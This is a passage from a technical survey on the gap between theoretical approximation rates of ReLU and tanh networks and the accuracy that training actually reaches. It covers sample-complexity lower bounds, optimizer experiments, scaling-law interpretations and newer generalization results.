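Step size is another obstacle. In the 150-digit code that stores 50 values in groups of three digits, a change of about 10^(-10) generally rewrites every digit from the tenth on, and with them the values in 47 of the 50 cells. To correct only the 30th value, a step would have to equal k × 10^(-90), where k is a whole number with at most three digits. Gradient descent has no way to choose such a step, and a 32-bit weight, which holds about seven decimal digits, could not store the result.

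### What a finite number of samples can reveal

Even a perfect training method can use the target's values only at the sample points. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) studies how much this limits accuracy. The paper assumes only that networks can approximate the target well. For a given rate p, its class contains every function that ReLU networks with W nonzero weights can approximate with a uniform error of at most W^(-p), for every W. The theorem also limits the size of the weights and the number ℓ of weight layers, counting the output layer. The algorithms it covers, which include gradient descent, may choose n sample points, possibly at random, and then do any computation with the exact values of the target there.

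If all weights are at most 1 and ℓ is at least 3, the best possible worst-case uniform error falls like n to the power

−(1/d) · p/(p + ⌊ℓ/2⌋).

The exponent never exceeds 1/d in absolute value, however large p is. If the number of layers may grow without limit, no algorithm can guarantee an error that falls as a power of the number of samples n. For d = 10, p = 1 and ℓ = 3, the exponent is −1/20. Ignoring constants, for each function in the class some network with 100 weights reaches an error of 0.01, but no algorithm can guarantee that error with fewer than about 10^40 samples.

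This number follows from how steep a network can be. One layer can copy a signal into many units and the next can add up the copies, so every two layers can multiply the slope by up to about W. A network with 100 weights in three layers can therefore have a slope of around 100. To determine its values to within 0.01, the samples have to be about 0.0001 apart, so there are 10^4 along each side of the ten-dimensional cube and 10^40 in total.

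*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) gives a short proof that no algorithm can do better. If a cube with sides of 0.05 is centred on each of n = 10^10 samples in ten dimensions, the cubes fill at most 0.1 per cent of the space, wherever the samples lie. Almost every point is therefore the centre of a cube of the same size that contains no samples. A small network can compute a spike that fits inside this empty cube and is zero elsewhere. The spike, its negative and the zero function are all zero at every sample, so the algorithm returns the same answer for all three. That answer misses the spike or its negative by at least the height of the spike.

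A spike in such a small region contributes little to an average error. For the root-mean-square error, the 2025 proof shows that the exponent is at most 1/2 + 1/d, whereas the 2021 paper's upper bound was 3/2. In ten dimensions, this raises the minimum number of samples for an error of 0.01 from about 22 to about 2,150, ignoring constants. It is unknown whether the new bound is sharp. Grohs and Voigtlaender show that some algorithm achieves an exponent of at least 1/(2 + 2/p), as long as the depth grows no faster than a power of log W. For large p, this gives a rate close to n^(-1/2) in every dimension. Their result does not limit computing time, so the algorithm may be far too slow to run.

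Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that deep learning is unsuitable where high uniform accuracy is necessary and nothing is known about the target except that networks approximate it well. The condition on the target matters because the gap does not exist on the Hölder ball. There, a spike that fits between n samples has a height of at most order n^(-s/d), and the grid scheme achieves this rate from n samples, so the error has the same exponent in samples as in parameters. By the same spike argument, however, the doubled rate W^(-2s/d) requires at least on the order of W² samples, which is about 10^12 for a network with a million weights.

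### Early experiments

Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, tested whether training achieves the accuracy proved possible in theory. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of many widths and depths with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, on up to about 1,000 noise-free random samples, and repeated each run 20 times. They compared the networks with compressed sensing, a polynomial method that looks for a few large coefficients among about 3,000 candidates. The errors below are relative root-mean-square errors.

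| Target | Best trained networks | Polynomials |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−(cos x_1 + … + cos x_8)/64) | about 10^(-3) | almost 10^(-8) |
| A less smooth function of 8 variables | about 0.004 | about 0.02 |
| 1 where x_1 + … + x_d ≥ 0 and 0 elsewhere, d = 2 and 4 | no better than 0.01 | do not converge |

The first target is analytic, so the theory predicts very fast convergence for both methods. The polynomials reached eight digits of accuracy with the same samples, so the samples contained enough information. Networks can closely approximate polynomials, so the architecture was not the obstacle either. Adcock and Dexter prove that a particular network and training procedure would match the polynomial method, but the procedure imitates that method and has the same weakness on functions with jumps.

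The last target has the opposite problem. A ReLU network with two layers and five nonzero weights can approximate it with a root-mean-square error of √ε if one weight is 1/ε, so an error of 0.001 requires a weight of one million. Training started from weights close to zero and never made them large enough.

Some very wide and deep networks reached the required training error but had narrow spikes between the samples, such as one near x = 0.2334 in a network with 20 layers of 200 units. The sampling theorem uses spikes in the target, while here the target was smooth and the spikes were in the network's output. In both cases, the spikes don't affect the values at the sample points.

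Michaud and colleagues compared how well ReLU networks and linear simplex interpolation approximate formulas from physics. Linear simplex interpolation connects neighbouring samples into triangles (or their higher-dimensional counterparts) and interpolates linearly inside each. Both methods produce piecewise linear functions, and both had the same number of parameters in each comparison. The interpolation error followed the classical rate for s = 2, W^(-2/d), almost exactly. It was lower than the networks' error on problems with one or two variables and higher on problems with more. In one dimension, the networks did worse entirely because of optimization error, since a ReLU layer can reproduce every piecewise linear function with one unit per breakpoint.

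An even clearer case is the target x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + x_3y_3. Twelve units with a smooth activation function can compute it as accurately as the number format allows, but training never brought the error within ten orders of magnitude of that limit. Michaud and colleagues examined the training error around the weights that Adam finds and describe a narrow canyon, steep in a few directions and almost flat in the rest. Adam's steps go back and forth across the steep directions instead of moving along the flat ones.

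BFGS, an optimizer that also estimates curvature, reduced the error by several orders of magnitude. Training another small network on the remaining error and adding its output reduced the error further. On simple one-variable targets, the combination reached errors around 10^(-14), close to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. On the six-variable target, it reduced the error only from 10^(-2) to 10^(-4). BFGS also requires too much computation for large networks.

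### Newer experiments

Experiments from 2025 confirm the accuracy problem on even simpler targets. *DeePoly* (2025) trained networks of one to three layers, with one to three tanh units in each, on the function y = x. A single unit suffices in principle, since

tanh(hx)/h ≈ x for small h,

with an error of about h²/3 at x = 1. For h = 0.01 that is 0.00003, with an output weight of 100. Trained in single precision, the networks had average errors of 0.01 to 0.02 with Adam and 0.0002 to 0.0009 with L-BFGS, a version of BFGS that needs less memory. Extra units and layers hardly helped. The good weights lie on a narrow ridge, where one weight must grow exactly as fast as the other shrinks.

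Liu, Baig and colleagues (2025), in *BWLER*, separated the effect of the optimizer from that of the network. They fitted tanh networks with up to 400,000 parameters to sine waves on the interval from −1 to 1, using 100 random samples. For sin(4x), the error stalled at around 10^(-8). The paper's text calls this a relative error, but the plot labels it a mean squared error, which would make the relative error about 10^(-4). Increasing the number of parameters a thousandfold reduced the error only 10 to 100 times. This is an exponent between 1/3 and 2/3, whereas classical theory allows any exponent for a function as smooth as the sine. A polynomial with 20 to 50 terms, fitted by least squares, was up to 10,000 times as accurate as the best network.

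The polynomial was also trained with Adam, using its values at a fixed set of points as the parameters, and its error fell almost as fast as that of the least-squares fit. Gradient descent could therefore find an accurate solution when the model was linear in its parameters. In another version, a tanh network supplied the values at the fixed points and polynomial interpolation filled in the rest, which reduced the network's error by a factor of up to 100,000. The advantage depends on smooth targets. On differential equations with smooth solutions, the polynomial model came close to machine precision, but on Burgers' equation, whose solution has a very steep section, it only matched ordinary networks.

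A later paper, *HiPreNets* (2025), also trained in stages. It fitted one small tanh network to a physics formula with a million samples, then three more to the remaining errors, all with BFGS. The combined network had a lower error than a single wider or deeper one.

None of these experiments tests a worst-case rate, which would require testing the hardest function in a class at each network size. But a trained network that falls short of its architecture's proved rate on even one easy function has failed to match the theorem. This happened repeatedly on smooth, low-dimensional targets.

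### Can scaling laws measure an approximation rate?

In large experiments, the error of a network often falls like a power of the number of parameters. Researchers call this a scaling law. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed to read the power as an approximation rate. They suppose that the inputs lie on a set of low intrinsic dimension d′ and that, with plentiful data, training comes close to the best fit on that set. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, so its error falls like W^(-2/d′) for a smooth target, and its squared error like

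W^(-4/d′).

An exponent of 0.4 would thus mean an effective dimension of 10. Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction by training networks to imitate other, random networks, which let them vary the dimension. They measured the dimension and the exponent independently and report that the two are related as predicted. They also tested the theory on image classifiers and GPT-type language models.

The formula cannot determine the dimension from an exponent alone, because the classical rate depends only on s/d. An exponent of 0.4 means dimension 5 if the target has smoothness 1 instead of 2, and dimension 20 if the network somehow reached the doubled rate for s = 2. Michaud and colleagues stress that Sharma and Kaplan's 4/d′ is a lower bound on the exponent, so faster decay does not contradict the theory, which makes the theory harder to refute.

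Their own experiments support another explanation, that the effective dimension describes how the target is composed and not the set of inputs. They drew the inputs uniformly from a box, so the intrinsic dimension was equal to the number of variables, but the error of the ReLU networks often fell like W^(-2/2), as if there were only two variables. Two is the largest number of inputs to any single operation in these formulas. Networks with each formula's structure built in had similar errors to ordinary ones and slightly better scaling, which suggests that the ordinary networks had learned the structure in training. The two explanations overlap, because Sharma and Kaplan had already found that for a sum of functions of separate groups of variables, the largest group determines the exponent.

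The most serious objection is that a measured exponent may have nothing to do with approximation. On the target x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + x_3y_3, the architecture error falls abruptly to almost zero at 12 units, but the measured error kept declining smoothly as the networks grew. An effective dimension estimated from this curve would reflect the training method. One check is to repeat the measurement with a stronger optimizer, since an approximation rate should not depend on the optimizer. An exponent is better evidence when it agrees with an independently measured dimension, as in the experiments with random networks.

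### Choosing weights at random

Theorems about regression usually assume that training reaches the smallest possible training error. Several results from 2026 study other ways of obtaining the weights. In October, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, analysed the simplest: draw the weights uniformly at random from all those, within a fixed range, for which the network fits every sample to within a tolerance τ. Suppose the large network has width N and depth L, and a small network of width N_0 and depth L_0 approximates the target to within τ/2. Up to logarithms, the random network then differs from the target by more than τ on at most a fraction

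N_0 · L_0 · N · L / n

of the inputs, with high probability.

The proof compares the volumes of good and wrong weight settings that fit the data. A setting that is wrong on a fraction t of the inputs fits n random samples with probability at most (1 − t)^n ≤ e^(-tn), so wrong settings that fit the data take up very little of the weight space. Good settings take up more, because the large network can contain the small one in many ways. The large network's spare units can have almost any weights, as long as their connections into the small network are close to zero. There are about N_0 · N of these connections per layer, so the logarithm of the good volume is of order −N_0 · N · L, times a factor of order L_0 for the precision that a deep network requires. When tn exceeds the absolute value of this logarithm, good settings make up most of the volume that fits the data.

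For a large network of width 1,000 and depth 10, which has about ten million weights, and a small network of width 10 and depth 5, the numerator of the bound is 500,000. The bound can therefore be useful with fewer samples than weights. This helps explain why large networks can generalize even if the optimizer has no special preference for simple solutions.

The guarantee is weak on the Hölder ball. The average absolute error falls like n^(-s/(s+2d)), up to logarithms. For s = 2 and d = 20, halving the error takes about two million times as many samples, compared with 1,024 times for a grid of noise-free samples. If m labels are wrong, the bound grows by N · L_0 · m/n, so in the example it guarantees nothing unless fewer than about one label in 5,000 is wrong. For functions of Barron type and networks of fixed width, the rate matches the known minimax rate, up to logarithms. Madhow and Wang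 note that the method is infeasible to run, because finding a random point among the weights that fit the data is too hard.

### Training a separate network for each query

Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, propose a procedure that can be run in practice. To predict the output at a point x, it trains a small network on only the k samples nearest to x. They prove that with the right k, the squared error at x is of order n^(-2s/(2s+d′)), up to logarithms, where s ≤ 1 is the smoothness near x and d′ is the intrinsic dimension of the inputs. No estimator has a better rate at a single point. A second rule chooses k from the data, so the procedure adapts to the smoothness near each query. Earlier theorems about trained networks bound only the average error, which can be small even if the network is badly wrong in a small region.

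Banerjee and Sarkar illustrate the method on the Doppler function, which oscillates quickly near 0 and slowly near 1, with 1,000 samples and noise of standard deviation 0.1. A single ReLU network with 16 units had a median squared error of 0.023, compared with 0.003 for local networks with k = 5. The comparison favors the local method because a layer of 16 ReLU units has at most 17 straight pieces, too few to follow the function's roughly 40 half-waves however it is trained. They argue that a larger network would overfit where the function is smooth, which is plausible at this noise level. Their theorem still assumes that each small network reaches its smallest possible training error. This is easier to believe for 5 units and a few samples than for a large network, but every prediction requires its own training run.

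### Rates in terms of weight size

Gradient methods tend to find solutions with small weights in several settings that theorists have analysed. This is a reason to measure a network by the product K of its layers' norms, as Huang and colleagues do. They use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. On the Hölder ball, for a depth L of about 2 log₂(d + s), the uniform error is at most of order

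K^(-2s/(2 + d(L+1))),

and this holds for every width above a threshold that depends on K. Making the network wider does no harm, because the norm controls the error.

The proof uses wide layers because it has to avoid the deep sawtooth construction, where every additional layer multiplies the norm. For x between 0 and 1, x² is the integral of 2 · max(x − t, 0) over t from 0 to 1, so an evenly weighted sum of many ReLU units approximates x². Doubling the number of units halves the weight of each one, so the norms stay bounded.

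We can compare this with the classical rate by choosing the smallest permitted width. K is then a power of the width, the number of parameters W is of order width squared, and the error is of order

W^(-s/(2d+s)).

The construction keeps the norm small, but its error falls more slowly with the number of parameters W. For s = 2 and d = 16, the rate is W^(-1/17), compared with the classical W^(-1/8). The theorem also proves only that such a network exists. Weight decay, which adds a penalty on squared weights to the training error, pushes training towards small norms, but Huang and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds the network with the stated K and error.
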